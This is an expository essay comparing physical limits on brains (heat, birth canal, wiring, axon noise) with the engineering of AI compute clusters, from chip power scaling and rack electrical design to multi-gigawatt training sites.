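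Exercise in hot weather can be dangerous because it raises the brain's oxygen use and may reduce its blood flow. *Brain strain*, a review of the brain in extreme environments, notes that motivated people can push their core temperature above 40 °C, and that the brain's oxygen use rises by about 6% per degree. Heavy breathing lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood, which narrows the brain's vessels. *Physiological Function during Exercise and Environmental Stress in Humans* puts the resulting drop in blood flow at about 20%, although *Brain strain* also cites a study that found a 10% increase.

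On the more worrying figure, blood flow to the brain falls by 20%, while the brain produces perhaps 20% more heat because the body is 3 °C warmer. The temperature gap between brain and blood then grows from 0.33 °C to about 0.5 °C. Almost all of the brain's warming comes from the 3 °C by which muscles and weather have heated the blood.

### Recordings from working brains

Physiologists have measured brain temperature during activity most thoroughly in rats. Kiyatkin (2019), in *Brain temperature and its role in physiology and pathophysiology*, describes experiments in which he and his colleagues placed tiny thermometers in several brain regions and in the main artery of the abdomen. The rats could move freely, and the researchers put them in a new cage, played a sound, introduced another rat or pinched their tails.

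The brain was warmer than the arterial blood from the start. After each stimulus, it began to warm within 10 seconds, and it warmed faster and further than the blood. Moving the rat to a new cage had the largest effect, about 1.7 °C. When Kiyatkin's team repeated the sound over several sessions, the response gradually disappeared, which suggests that the warming depended on how much the sound aroused the rat.

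Since the brain warmed before its blood supply, the early heat must have come largely from the brain itself. Heat retention also contributes to the later part of the rise. *Central and Peripheral Mechanisms Underlying Physiological and Drug-Induced Fluctuations in Brain Oxygen* explains that arousal narrows the vessels in a rat's skin, so the whole animal retains more heat. Kiyatkin finds temperature swings of 2 to 4 °C during normal behaviour.

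In people, by contrast, arterial blood warms faster than blood from the brain in the first minutes of cycling, and the difference between them narrows from 0.33 to about 0.1 °C. Heat from the muscles is therefore warming the brain. Mental activity can even cool the active part of the brain, because blood flow there rises by more than oxygen use, leaving each millilitre of blood with less heat to remove. *Coupling between changes in human brain temperature and oxidative metabolism* (Yablonskiy, Ackerman and Raichle, 2000) reports that brain temperature fell by 0.2 °C on average when volunteers were given a long visual stimulus, although individual changes reached 1 °C in either direction.

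Near the surface, the same extra blood can warm the brain instead. *Physiological and Pathological Brain Activation in the Anesthetized Rat* reports a cortical temperature of only 32.4 °C in rats with a body temperature of 37 °C. The cortex warmed by 0.4 °C when the researchers stimulated the whiskers and by 1.8 °C during seizures, as more warm blood flowed in. Local temperature change is therefore a poor measure of a region's activity.

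### How far real brains are from overheating

Karbowski's 2009 model is the most direct attempt to find the point at which heat would limit the brain's design. He calculated how much sodium enters a neuron at a given firing rate, then how much heat the pumps release when they remove it. He balanced this heat against the heat lost through blood flow, conduction and the scalp. Thinner fibres heat the tissue more because they pack more membrane into each litre. Halving their diameter doubles the temperature difference between the deep brain and its blood.

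In the model, the deep brain is only 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer than the blood in mammals from rats to humans. Karbowski calculated that, even at the worst firing rate, fibres would have to thin to about 0.05 micrometres, roughly a tenth of the effective thickness of real fibres, before this difference reached 5 °C. Put another way, the pumps' maximum current would have to grow 10 to 100 times relative to blood flow before heat became a limit.

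The model counts only the 5.4 watts of heat from the sodium pumps in a human brain, about a third of the 15.4-watt total. It also has the scalp losing so much heat that blood warms the brain overall, but jugular blood is warmer than arterial blood, so blood must carry heat away. The scalp error barely affects the deep brain, where the surface has no influence. With all the heat included, the deep brain is 0.33 °C warmer than arterial blood, and heat production could grow about 15-fold at constant blood flow before the difference reached 5 °C. This is still a wide margin, though near the low end of Karbowski's range.

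### The radiator hypothesis

In 1990, the anthropologist Dean Falk proposed that heat once limited the size of the human brain. According to her "radiator" hypothesis, our ancestors evolved a denser network of small veins through the skull as they adapted to walking upright in hot, open country. Blood cooled by sweat in the face and scalp could then flow inwards and cool the brain, which removed a limit on its size.

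Blood cooled in the skin of the head has a route into the skull. The 2016 review by Wang and colleagues describes veins that cross the skull and have no valves, so blood can flow through them in either direction, and the forehead has one of the highest densities of sweat glands on the body. But these veins don't feed the brain's capillaries, so they could cool deep tissue only by first cooling the arterial blood.

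Cats, dogs and sheep cool the blood going to the brain in the carotid rete, a mesh of fine arteries bathed in venous blood. Humans lack this mesh. Their arteries and veins do touch at the base of the skull, but the contact is short, the artery walls are thick and the blood moves fast, so little heat passes between them.

Experiments on people also give the hypothesis little support. During 45 minutes of cycling, blood leaving the brain stayed warmer than both arterial blood and the gullet, a standard place to measure core temperature. *Influence of intranasal and carotid cooling on cerebral temperature balance and oxygenation* (Nybo, Wanscher and Secher, 2014) reports attempts to cool the brains of six resting men. Cold balloons in the nose lowered the temperature of arterial and jugular blood equally, by 0.3 °C, so they cooled the whole body. Blowing extra air through the nose and cooling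 the neck over the carotid arteries didn't lower the temperature of jugular blood at all. These results don't rule out some cooling of the brain's surface, but the veins would have had to cool the brain much more than that to remove a limit on its size.

### Oxygen runs short before the brain overheats

At its current blood flow, a brain would run out of oxygen at three times its current heat output, but it would need about 15 times that output to reach 42 °C. More blood flow would supply more oxygen but also remove more heat. As long as a brain burns its fuel with oxygen from the blood, its deep tissue can settle at most about 1 °C warmer than the arriving blood, however active it is. That extra degree could change how neurons behave, but it would cause damage only if the blood arrived at about 41 °C or more.

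Heat doesn't limit today's brains, except when exercise, weather or illness overheats the whole body. A much more active brain would first need more oxygen, and then a stronger heart and a body that could shed the extra heat.

A brain's size has little effect on its internal temperature. A brain twice as large would be no warmer if it produced the same heat and received the same blood flow per gram. Karbowski concludes that brains could in principle grow beyond 5 kg, the mass of the largest known.

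## How birth, growth and wiring limit the size of a brain

A brain much larger than ours could still get rid of its heat, and most people can now afford the food to run one. But a newborn's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a larger brain needs longer connections between its neurons. The pelvis is the better-known limit, though wiring probably has more influence on what a large brain can do.

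### Washburn's obstetrical dilemma

The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn coined the term "obstetrical dilemma" in 1960, according to Haeusler, Grunstra and colleagues (2021) in *The obstetrical dilemma hypothesis*. With dates from Rosenberg and Trevathan (2014), in *Evolutionary obstetrics*, his argument runs as follows:

1. Human ancestors began to walk upright 5 to 7 million years ago.
2. Upright walking favoured a compact pelvis, with the hip joints close to the joints that connect the pelvis to the spine. The same bones form the walls of the birth canal, so the canal became tighter.
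3. From about 2 million years ago, brains grew dramatically, and newborns had larger heads.
4. Evolution resolved the conflict by bringing birth forward to a stage when the head still fits. The infant is therefore helpless, and most of its brain growth happens outside the womb.

The human birth canal is widest from side to side at the top and from front to back lower down, so the baby usually has to turn its head as it passes through.

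*Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) reports that a human newborn's brain is 28% the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth writes in SAPIENS that a human infant reaches 40% of its adult brain size, the share a chimpanzee has at birth, at about seven months. If early birth had caused the gap, human pregnancy would have to last about 16 months to deliver an equally developed baby.

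A human newborn's brain is only 28% of its adult weight, mainly because the adult brain is so large. At 28% of 1.4 kg, the newborn's brain weighs about 390 grams, roughly as much as an adult chimpanzee's. Human newborns also weigh about twice as much as great ape newborns. Human pregnancy isn't short by ape standards either. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* gives its length as 38 weeks for humans, gorillas and orangutans, and 32 for chimpanzees.

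### Does the mother's metabolism end pregnancy?

Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, rejected the fourth step. (Altriciality is helplessness at birth.) They accept that the pelvis and the large head make birth difficult, but they see little evidence that the pelvis changed the timing of birth. In their account, the limit is how much energy the mother's body can process day after day. The fetus brings her closer to that limit as it grows, and labour begins when it needs more energy than she can supply.

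To locate the ceiling, they compared a pregnant woman's energy needs with her resting energy use before pregnancy:

**metabolic scope = (energy used per day + energy stored in new fat and protein) ÷ resting energy use before pregnancy**

The data came from 12 British women. In week 36 of pregnancy, they used an average of 2,689 kilocalories a day and stored another 214. The total was 2.0 times their resting rate before pregnancy, which was 1,446 kilocalories a day. Their scope was therefore 2.0, and the ceiling under the hypothesis is about 2.1.

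Cordey and colleagues repeated the calculation with 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries. The highest scope in each study ranged from 1.86 to 2.39. Average scope rose steadily until birth, whereas it should level off near a ceiling. In four of the studies, the women exceeded 2.1 by week 36, and Cordey and colleagues found no reports of early births among them. However, one of the 12 studies had excluded five women for giving birth early, which weakens this last point.

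The fetus's energy use is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. By Dunsworth's own figures for fetal growth, a fetus would not cross a ceiling of 2.1 until it needed about 750 kilocalories a day, when it would weigh 4.9 kg. The average newborn in these studies weighed 3.35 kg, which corresponds to about 300 kilocalories a day. A looser version of the hypothesis, in which the ceiling applies to mother and fetus together, avoids this problem but still does not explain how the women who went above 2.1 stayed pregnant.

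In *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) respond to both sides. They concede that evolution did not shorten human pregnancy, which removes Washburn's fourth step, but maintain that there is a conflict over the size of the pelvis. They also argue that fetal size, the mother's energy supply and the birth canal must have evolved together. Haeusler and Webb co-wrote both of these 2023 papers, so the papers' conclusions are not independent.

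### Why the birth canal stays small

A wider canal would make birth safer, so it must also have had a disadvantage. Grunstra and colleagues cite medical data showing that women with smaller canals have a higher risk of obstructed labour, while those with larger canals have a higher risk of pelvic floor disorders. In these disorders, the muscles and connective tissue at the bottom of the pelvis fail to hold up the organs above. Before modern medicine, both obstructed labour and pelvic floor disorders could be fatal.

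The risk of a pelvic floor disorder rises gradually with the size of the birth canal, but a head that is slightly too large may not get through at all. In the cliff-edge model, evolution therefore produces an average head size, relative to the canal, that is close to the limit, and ordinary variation puts a few births beyond it. This would explain why obstructed labour never disappeared, though Grunstra and colleagues acknowledge that the argument comes from a model, not direct observation.

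The evidence that walking keeps the birth canal small is weaker. Warrener, Lewton and colleagues found that a wider pelvis did not increase energy use during locomotion (*A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, 2015). Grunstra and colleagues object that the participants were young recreational runners, who are unlikely to include anyone with a pelvis badly suited to running. When Grunstra and colleagues reanalysed another team's simulations of 23 women, they found that wider hips went with higher energy use in the hip muscles, but the effect shrank to about a third of its size after they corrected for body mass, height and speed.

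Frémondière, Haeusler and colleagues (2024), in *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation in Hominin Evolution*, studied birth in australopithecines, upright-walking relatives of humans with brains about the size of an ape's. They fitted a statistical model to 131 births at a hospital in Marseille, then applied it to six reconstructed australopithecine pelves and three possible newborn head sizes. The model predicted normal births only when the newborn's brain weighed 110 grams or less, about 25 to 28% of adult size. If that is right, upright walking made birth a tight fit long before brains grew large.

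Their result depends heavily on how accurately the fossils were reconstructed. For some reconstructions, the model predicted that even the smallest head would need a Caesarean section, which can't have been normal for a species that survived. The Marseille women also weren't typical, since doctors had scanned them for reasons such as a scarred uterus or a suspected mismatch between head and pelvis. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* also cites fossil evidence that the human pattern of rapid brain growth after birth appeared millions of years after upright walking.

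Neanderthals had large-brained babies like ours but differently shaped pelves, so they help separate the effects of birth and walking on pelvic shape. In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion from the Palomas and Dederiyeh pelves* (2026), Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues reconstructed the pelves of a young Neanderthal woman from Spain and a Neanderthal infant from Syria. They compared the woman with two other adult Neanderthals and 112 living adults. The pelvic regions that matter for birth were similar in females of both species and larger than in males, while those that matter for walking differed between the species.

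Zollikofer and colleagues also found that, in living humans, women's wider birth canals don't come with hip joints that are further apart relative to the size of the pelvis. Women have more room inside the pelvis partly because the heads of their thigh bones are smaller. A wide canal that doesn't push the hip joints apart shouldn't make walking much harder. The researchers conclude that for at least several hundred thousand years the main conflict has probably been between birth and a stable pelvic floor. They reached this conclusion partly by elimination, from three adult Neanderthals whose soft tissue has not survived, but it agrees with the medical data on living women.

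### The fit in other primates

Textbooks often illustrate the human dilemma with a diagram based on measurements by the primatologist Adolph Schultz in the 1940s. It shows the human baby's head nearly filling the birth canal, while the heads of most other primate babies fit easily. Schultz measured the opening from the front of the pelvis to the top of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. This is often the tightest point in humans, but in other primates the sacrum sits higher and the baby's head meets a lower part of the bone.

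Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, measured the birth canal at its narrowest point in each species. They used three-dimensional scans of 130 adult females from 29 primate species and compared the openings with the heads of 40 newborns. They also modelled the head in a realistic birth position, which is usually back of the head first in humans and face first in other primates. For non-human primates, the new method gave openings that were on average 11% smaller than the old one did.

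Humans had the tightest fit between a newborn's head and the mother's pelvic opening of any living ape, but several small primates, including bushbabies, squirrel monkeys and tamarins, had a tighter one. The ratio of head to opening was 1.87 in tamarins and 1.92 in squirrel monkeys, where anything above 1 means that the head is larger than the opening. Across all 29 species, the ratio fell with roughly the −0.25 power of the mother's weight, so a species ten times as heavy had a ratio about 43% lower. Smaller primates tend to give birth to relatively large babies through relatively small openings. Humans are heavy enough that they should have an easy fit, but their newborns' heads are unusually large and their pelvic openings unusually small for an ape of their size.

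Squirrel monkeys can give birth despite the tight fit between the infant's head and the mother's pelvis because their pelvic ligaments loosen during labour and let the hip bones separate, which doubles the area of the opening. Birth is still risky for them, and in one captive colony 16% of infants were stillborn. Japanese macaques also have a fairly tight fit, but researchers who followed 281 of them over 27 years found no deaths linked to birth. Grunstra (2026) reviewed mammals more widely in *Humans are not unique* and found that difficult birth is common among placental mammals.

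### Does the birth canal cap intelligence?

The birth canal limits the size of a newborn's head, but about a kilogram of the human brain grows after birth. The human brain grows about 3.6-fold between birth and adulthood, compared with about 2.5-fold for a chimpanzee's. If the human brain grew fivefold from the same starting size, it would weigh nearly 2 kg in adulthood without any change to the pelvis.

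A better argument for the claim is that most of the cortex's neurons form before birth. Later growth is largely longer branches, more synapses and insulation for the axons, so a baby whose small head held too few neurons might not be able to add the rest later. But newborn neurons are small, and nobody has shown that a newborn's brain must weigh at least 390 grams to hold an adult's full number. Growing a larger brain after birth would also mean more years of feeding and protecting a child whose brain already uses up to about two thirds of its resting energy.

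Other mammals have avoided the problem by being large. An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kg and a sperm whale's about 8 kg, so Karbowski's figure of 5 kg for the largest known brain is too low. Neither animal appears to be more intelligent than humans, which suggests that something other than birth limits what a large brain can do. In rich countries, Caesarean sections have removed much of the danger for babies with large heads, but this has not produced adults with noticeably larger brains.

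### Longer wires, slower signals

The cortex consists of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses, and white matter, which contains the long axons that connect distant regions. Myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals, gives white matter its colour. White matter takes up a growing share of the brain as brains get larger, according to Scientific American. In 2000, Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski estimated that white matter volume grows as grey matter volume to the power of 1.23. By that estimate, a cortex with ten times as much grey matter would have about 17 times as much white matter.

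| Relation | Approximate exponent | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass with body mass, across mammals | 0.75 | 1.7 times the brain mass |
| White matter with grey matter | 1.23 | 2.3 times the white matter |
| Signal speed with axon width | 0.5 | 1.4 times the speed |
| Brain mass with number of neurons, in rodents | 1.5 | 2.8 times the brain mass |
| Brain mass with number of neurons, in primates | 1 | 2 times the brain mass |

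The human brain has too few synapses to connect every neuron directly to every other. It has 86 billion neurons and at most 10¹⁵ synapses, which gives each neuron at most about 12,000 connections on average, enough to reach no more than one in seven million of the others. If the number of neurons doubled and each kept the same number of synapses, that fraction would halve.

Distance also slows communication. A brain of 1.4 litres is about 14 cm across if we treat it as a ball. At 30 metres per second, the speed Legg gave for signals in the brain, crossing it takes

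**0.14 m ÷ 30 m/s ≈ 4.7 milliseconds**

An axon without myelin can be as slow as one metre per second, and at that speed a signal would need 140 milliseconds to travel 14 centimetres. If the brain doubled in every dimension, to about 11 litres, that distance would become 28 centimetres. A signal travelling at 30 metres per second would then need 9.3 milliseconds, unless thicker axons made it faster.

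By the rule in the table, an unmyelinated axon must be four times as wide to carry signals twice as fast. In a brain eight times as large, the axon would also be twice as long, so it would fill 32 times its old volume. It would use about eight times as much energy, because energy use rises in proportion to both width and length. The speed of a myelinated axon rises roughly in proportion to its width, so it would need to be only twice as wide and would fill eight times its old volume, the same share of the brain as before. But a brain eight times as large, with neurons packed as densely as in ours, would also have eight times as many neurons. If each had a myelinated axon of this size, the axons together would fill 64 times their old volume.

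As brains get larger across species, their axons thicken, but not enough to prevent longer delays, and each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that large brains compensate by dividing into more specialised areas, with dense wiring inside each area and few long connections between them. The split between left and right hemispheres has the same benefit. If the bundle of axons between the hemispheres grew fast enough to maintain both connectivity and speed, it would push them so far apart that the extra distance would cancel the gain.

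Limiting long connections seems to reduce cognitive performance. Edward Bullmore and colleagues found that, among 29 healthy people, those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. A later study by Emiliano Santarnecchi linked shorter paths between areas with higher IQ. Both findings are correlations, so they don't prove that better wiring caused the higher scores.

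### Why axons can't keep shrinking

Thinner axons would leave room for more neurons, but noise sets a minimum width. Ion channels, the protein gates that open during a spike, are so small that thermal motion can open them by accident. A single accidental opening can set off a false spike in a very thin axon, but not in a wide one, where the signal depends on many channels. Stiffer channels would be more reliable but would take more energy to operate.

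The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six accidental spikes per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. The figure of six must describe a small minority of axons, because Lennie's energy budget allows cortical neurons an average of at most about one spike per second.

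As nerve fibres get thinner, noise also becomes a problem well before heat does. In Karbowski's model, fibres would have to shrink to about 50 nanometres before the brain overheated, which is a third or a quarter of the width at which noise becomes the limit.

### How primates pack in more neurons

Axons can't shrink much further, but cell bodies and their branches vary greatly in size between species. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so each gram holds fewer of them. A rodent brain with twice the mass of another rodent species' brain has only about 60% more neurons. But an owl monkey's brain has about twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons.

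Herculano-Houzel found that in primates only a few cortical neurons grow much larger as the brain expands. These large cells may carry most of the long-distance signals, which would let the other neurons stay small and close together. This is a plausible explanation of how primates keep a large brain connected, but the cell counts alone don't prove that the large neurons carry those signals.

A brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 45 kg if it followed the rodent scaling rule, rather than the 1.4 kg of a human brain. *Scientific American* says such a brain would need far too much food, but this conflicts with Herculano-Houzel's other finding that energy use per neuron is nearly the same in rodents and primates. By that finding, the 45 kg brain would use about as much energy as ours. Its drawbacks would instead be its weight and the signal delays caused by the distance between its neurons.

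Brain mass can be a misleading guide to intelligence, as elephants show. About 97% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that coordinates movement, leaving about 3% for the cortex and the rest of the brain. In humans, the cortex alone has about 22%, using Lennie's figure of 19 billion cortical neurons. Elephant neurons are also about six times as large as ours and further apart. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth considers the number of cortical neurons and the speed of their signals the best predictors of intelligence across species, and humans rank high on both.

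### Which limits have the best evidence?

- **Wiring** has the best support. Longer distances mean longer delays or thicker axons as a matter of geometry, and measurements across species show brains paying both prices. This makes each added neuron less useful, but it doesn't set a maximum size.
- **Noise in thin axons** comes next. It follows from the known behaviour of ion channels, although the threshold of 150 to 200 nanometres is a calculation. It limits how densely a brain can pack its wiring.
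- **The pelvis** clearly limits the newborn's head, and the need for a stable pelvic floor now looks like a better explanation than walking for why the canal stays small. The evidence that it limits the adult brain is poor.
- **The mother's metabolism** may well influence how large a fetus grows, but the specific claim that a ceiling of about 2.1 times her resting rate triggers labour fits the data badly.

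## How chips are joined and powered up to a gigawatt

A company can't reach a gigawatt by making one chip larger and faster. Heat limits how fast each square centimetre of silicon can work, and the machines that print chips limit how large one chip can be. Engineers therefore join chips into packages, packages into racks and racks into sites, and each level needs more wiring and electricity.

### Why chips stopped getting faster

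The power that a chip uses to charge and discharge its wires and transistors (tiny switches) is

**P = α × C × V² × f**

C is the capacitance of the circuitry, or the charge it holds per volt, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. The factor α is the share of the circuitry that switches in an average cycle. Because power is proportional to the square of the voltage, cutting the voltage by 10% reduces power by 19% at the same clock frequency.

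In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. The second column of this table shows their result, now known as Dennard scaling. The other two columns show what happens when the voltage stays the same.

| Effect of making transistors 1.4 times smaller | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed, frequency rises | Voltage and frequency fixed |
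|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per cm² | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Power per cm² | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

For about three decades, each new generation of chips had twice as many transistors per square centimetre and ran faster, with little increase in power per area. This ended around 2005, when the supply voltage had fallen to about one volt. A switched-off transistor still leaks a little current, because thermal motion pushes some electrons over the barrier that should stop them. Lowering the voltage further lowers this barrier, and each tenth of a volt taken off it raises the leakage roughly tenfold. Thermal motion also limits how thin an axon can be.

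With the voltage nearly fixed, chipmakers could no longer raise the frequency without overheating the chip. Data-centre GPUs run at about 2 billion cycles per second, well below the 10 billion in Legg's comparison, although some links between chips signal faster. Chipmakers have instead used the extra transistors to do more operations in parallel. This suits neural networks, whose arithmetic is mostly multiplications that don't depend on each other. But power per area still rises with each generation, so a modern accelerator needs much more cooling than its predecessors.

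### The reticle limit

A larger chip can hold more parallel circuits, but the printing process limits its size. A lithography machine prints a chip by shining light through a patterned mask, called a reticle, onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer. It can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, or 858 square millimetres. The main piece of silicon in NVIDIA's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so it almost fills this area. The newest machines print finer details but can expose only half as much area at once.

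Chipmakers can build a larger processor by placing several pieces of silicon, called dies, next to each other in one package. Blackwell and Rubin accelerators each have two large dies, with a link between them fast enough for software to treat the pair as one chip. In Blackwell, this link carries 10 terabytes per second. Smaller dies also waste less silicon, because a defect ruins a smaller piece.

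The chip company Cerebras instead leaves the wafer whole. A lithography machine normally prints the same pattern many times, leaving narrow strips between the copies where a saw later cuts the chips apart. Cerebras and its manufacturer print wires across these strips, so the entire wafer works as one chip. The third version covers 46,225 square millimetres, 54 times the reticle limit. Some of its 900,000 small processors are bound to have defects, so the chip has spares and can route signals around the broken ones. A computer with this chip uses about 23 kilowatts, as much as 16 Blackwell Ultra accelerators.

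A standard wafer is only 30 centimetres wide, though, so even a wafer-scale chip is tiny compared with what the largest training runs need.

### From one accelerator to a rack

Accelerators in a rack exchange data through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, over copper cables. Copper uses little power but can carry such fast signals only a short distance. According to NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*, a more powerful system therefore has to pack more GPUs into a smaller space. From the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) to Blackwell, the power of each GPU rose by 75%, but power density per rack rose 3.4-fold.

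| Year | Accelerator | Power per accelerator | Accelerators per rack | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A100 | 400 W | 32 | about 26 kW |
| 2022 | H100 | 700 W | 32 | about 41 kW |
| 2024 | Blackwell | 1,200 W | 72 | about 120 kW |
| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | 72 | 132–140 kW |
| 2026 | Rubin | 1,800–2,300 W | 72 | up to 330 kW (supply) |
| Announced | Third-generation power supply | – | – | up to 570 kW (supply) |
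| Planned | Racks with 800-volt wiring throughout | – | – | up to 1 MW (supply) |

The first two rows assume that each rack holds four of NVIDIA's eight-accelerator servers at their maximum rated power. The figures of 330 and 570 kilowatts come from *800 VDC Architecture*, an NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, and the last figure comes from StorageReview. These three figures are the most the power equipment can deliver, so they overstate what a rack normally uses. For example, 72 Rubin accelerators at 2,300 watts each would need 166 kilowatts, about half of the 330.

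Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, will go into a rack design called Kyber, which NVIDIA says connects 576 GPUs. This figure probably counts dies, since NVIDIA once used the name NVL144 for the Rubin rack, which has 72 accelerators with two dies each. If each Rubin Ultra accelerator has four dies, as NVIDIA announced in 2025, a Kyber rack with 576 dies would have 144 accelerators.

### Why racks are moving to 800 volts

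Inside today's racks, metal bars carry direct current at 54 volts. For a given power, a lower voltage means a larger current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current:

**current = power ÷ voltage**

**heat lost = current² × resistance**

A one-megawatt rack would need about 18,500 amps at 54 volts but 1,250 amps at 800 volts. The higher voltage would reduce heat loss in the same conductor by a factor of about 220. Engineers could reduce losses at 54 volts with thicker bars, but NVIDIA estimates that one such rack would need up to 200 kg of copper. A gigawatt site with a thousand of these racks would need up to 200 tonnes for the bars alone.

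Fewer conversions save energy as well. Electricity typically reaches a site as alternating current at tens of thousands of volts. Transformers lower it to 415 volts, and it passes through a backup system before power supplies in each rack turn it into direct current at 54 volts. Further converters step it down for the chips. NVIDIA says the whole chain can be less than 90% efficient and expects 800-volt direct current to improve this by up to 5%. On a gigawatt site, a gain of 5 percentage points would free about 50 megawatts. NVIDIA sells the hardware, so its estimates may well be optimistic, but the advantage of a lower current follows from basic physics.

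The voltage still has to drop at the end, since a chip runs on less than one volt. In the Kyber design, a converter beside each GPU divides 800 volts by 64 to get about 12, and another stage lowers that to the voltage the chip uses. At an assumed 0.8 volts, a 1,400-watt accelerator takes 1,750 amps, more than a megawatt rack draws at 800 volts. Because the current is so high, the last conversion has to happen within centimetres of the chip.

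Huntington and Tu expect alternating-current and 800-volt systems to coexist. In older halls, a cabinet beside the racks can convert up to about 660 kilowatts, and NVIDIA planned to start producing these cabinets in the third quarter of 2026. A larger unit at the end of a row could supply 2 megawatts. For new halls, StorageReview describes blocks of 4.8 megawatts. By 2029, NVIDIA wants equipment that converts medium-voltage grid power directly to 800 volts.

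### A load that swings within milliseconds

A training cluster also strains the power supply because its accelerators all calculate at once, then slow down together while they exchange results. NVIDIA reports that a rack can go from about 30% of its full power to 100% and back within milliseconds. Across a large hall, power draw can rise and fall by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Joint research by NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI found that such swings can set off oscillations on the scale of a power grid.

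Capacitors near the racks smooth the fastest swings, and batteries at the grid connection handle slower ones. In the first 800-volt cabinets, each 18.3-kilowatt power supply can store 1,200 joules, enough to run at full output for

**1,200 J ÷ 18,300 W ≈ 0.066 seconds**

The brain has far less trouble with swings in power demand, since mental tasks barely change its energy use and its neurons don't all fire at once and then rest.

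### How to split one training run

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of a single accelerator. During training, each parameter typically takes up about 16 bytes, including its current value, the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 16 terabytes. A Blackwell Ultra accelerator has 288 gigabytes, so holding the model takes at least 56 of them, before counting the intermediate results.

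A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times: the model processes a batch of data, and every copy of it gets the same corrections to its parameters. Developers split this work in several ways at once:

- In **tensor parallelism**, several accelerators share each large multiplication and combine their partial results. They have to do this many times per step, so they usually sit in the same rack.
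- In **pipeline parallelism**, different accelerators hold different layers of the model and pass data along like an assembly line. Some of them sit idle while the line fills and empties.
- In **data parallelism**, many groups of accelerators each hold a full copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. At the end of each step, they average their corrections over the network.
- In **expert parallelism**, which works for models that use only some of their parts for each piece of text, different accelerators hold different parts and the network sends each piece to the right ones.

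Communication takes up a growing share of the time as a cluster gets larger. Suppose 10,000 accelerators need 9 seconds to process a batch and 1 second to exchange results. With 100,000 accelerators and the same batch, processing takes 0.9 seconds, but the exchange still takes at least 1 second. The total falls from 10 seconds to 1.9 at best, so ten times the hardware gives at most about 5.3 times the speed.

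Developers can hide some of this delay by exchanging the first results while the accelerators calculate the rest. They can also use larger batches, but beyond a certain size, extra data in each step teaches the model little. In practice, training runs perform well below the hardware's peak rate. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assume that they achieve 40% of it on average.

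### What failures cost

When one accelerator fails, all the others may have to stop, because each training step needs results from all of them. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, about one every three hours. That is roughly one interruption per accelerator every 5.8 years, so each device is fairly reliable. But at the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 would stop every 30 minutes, and one of a million every 3 minutes.

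Software limits the damage by regularly saving the state of the model, so that a run can restart from the last saved copy. Despite the failures, Meta kept its cluster training more than 90% of the time. If each failure wastes 10 minutes in lost work and restarting, the 16,384 accelerators lose about 5% of their time, 100,000 would lose a third, and a million would make no progress. Operators of larger clusters therefore need faster recovery, spare machines, and software that lets the rest of the cluster continue when a few machines fail.

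Distance is less of a problem for clusters than for brains. In the 4.7 milliseconds that a nerve signal needs to cross a human brain, light in a glass fibre travels about 940 kilometres. Data centres in different states can therefore exchange signals about as quickly as opposite sides of one brain, although moving enough data between them is harder.

Google DeepMind has already trained models across several sites, according to Epoch AI, and Pilz and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5. This helps developers get enough power, because several medium-sized grid connections are often easier to get than one very large one.

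### Sites of a gigawatt

Pilz and colleagues collected public data on 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened. Between 2019 and 2025, the peak performance of these systems, measured in dense 16-bit operations per second, grew by a factor of 2.5 per year. The growth came about equally from more chips and better chips. Energy efficiency improved by only 34% per year, so power needs doubled roughly every year.

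In January 2019, the system in the dataset that used the most power was Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 accelerators and 13 megawatts. By March 2025, it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 accelerators and about 300 megawatts. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so larger systems may have gone unreported.

Growth has since sped up. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the largest system would need 600 megawatts in June 2026 and a gigawatt a year later, but New Carlisle had already passed a gigawatt by November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026 and about 0.8 in November. If both estimates are right, the increase over those seven months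 equals the power used by roughly 26 million brains.

Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, has the power of 47 million brains:

**946,000,000 W ÷ 20 W ≈ 47 million**

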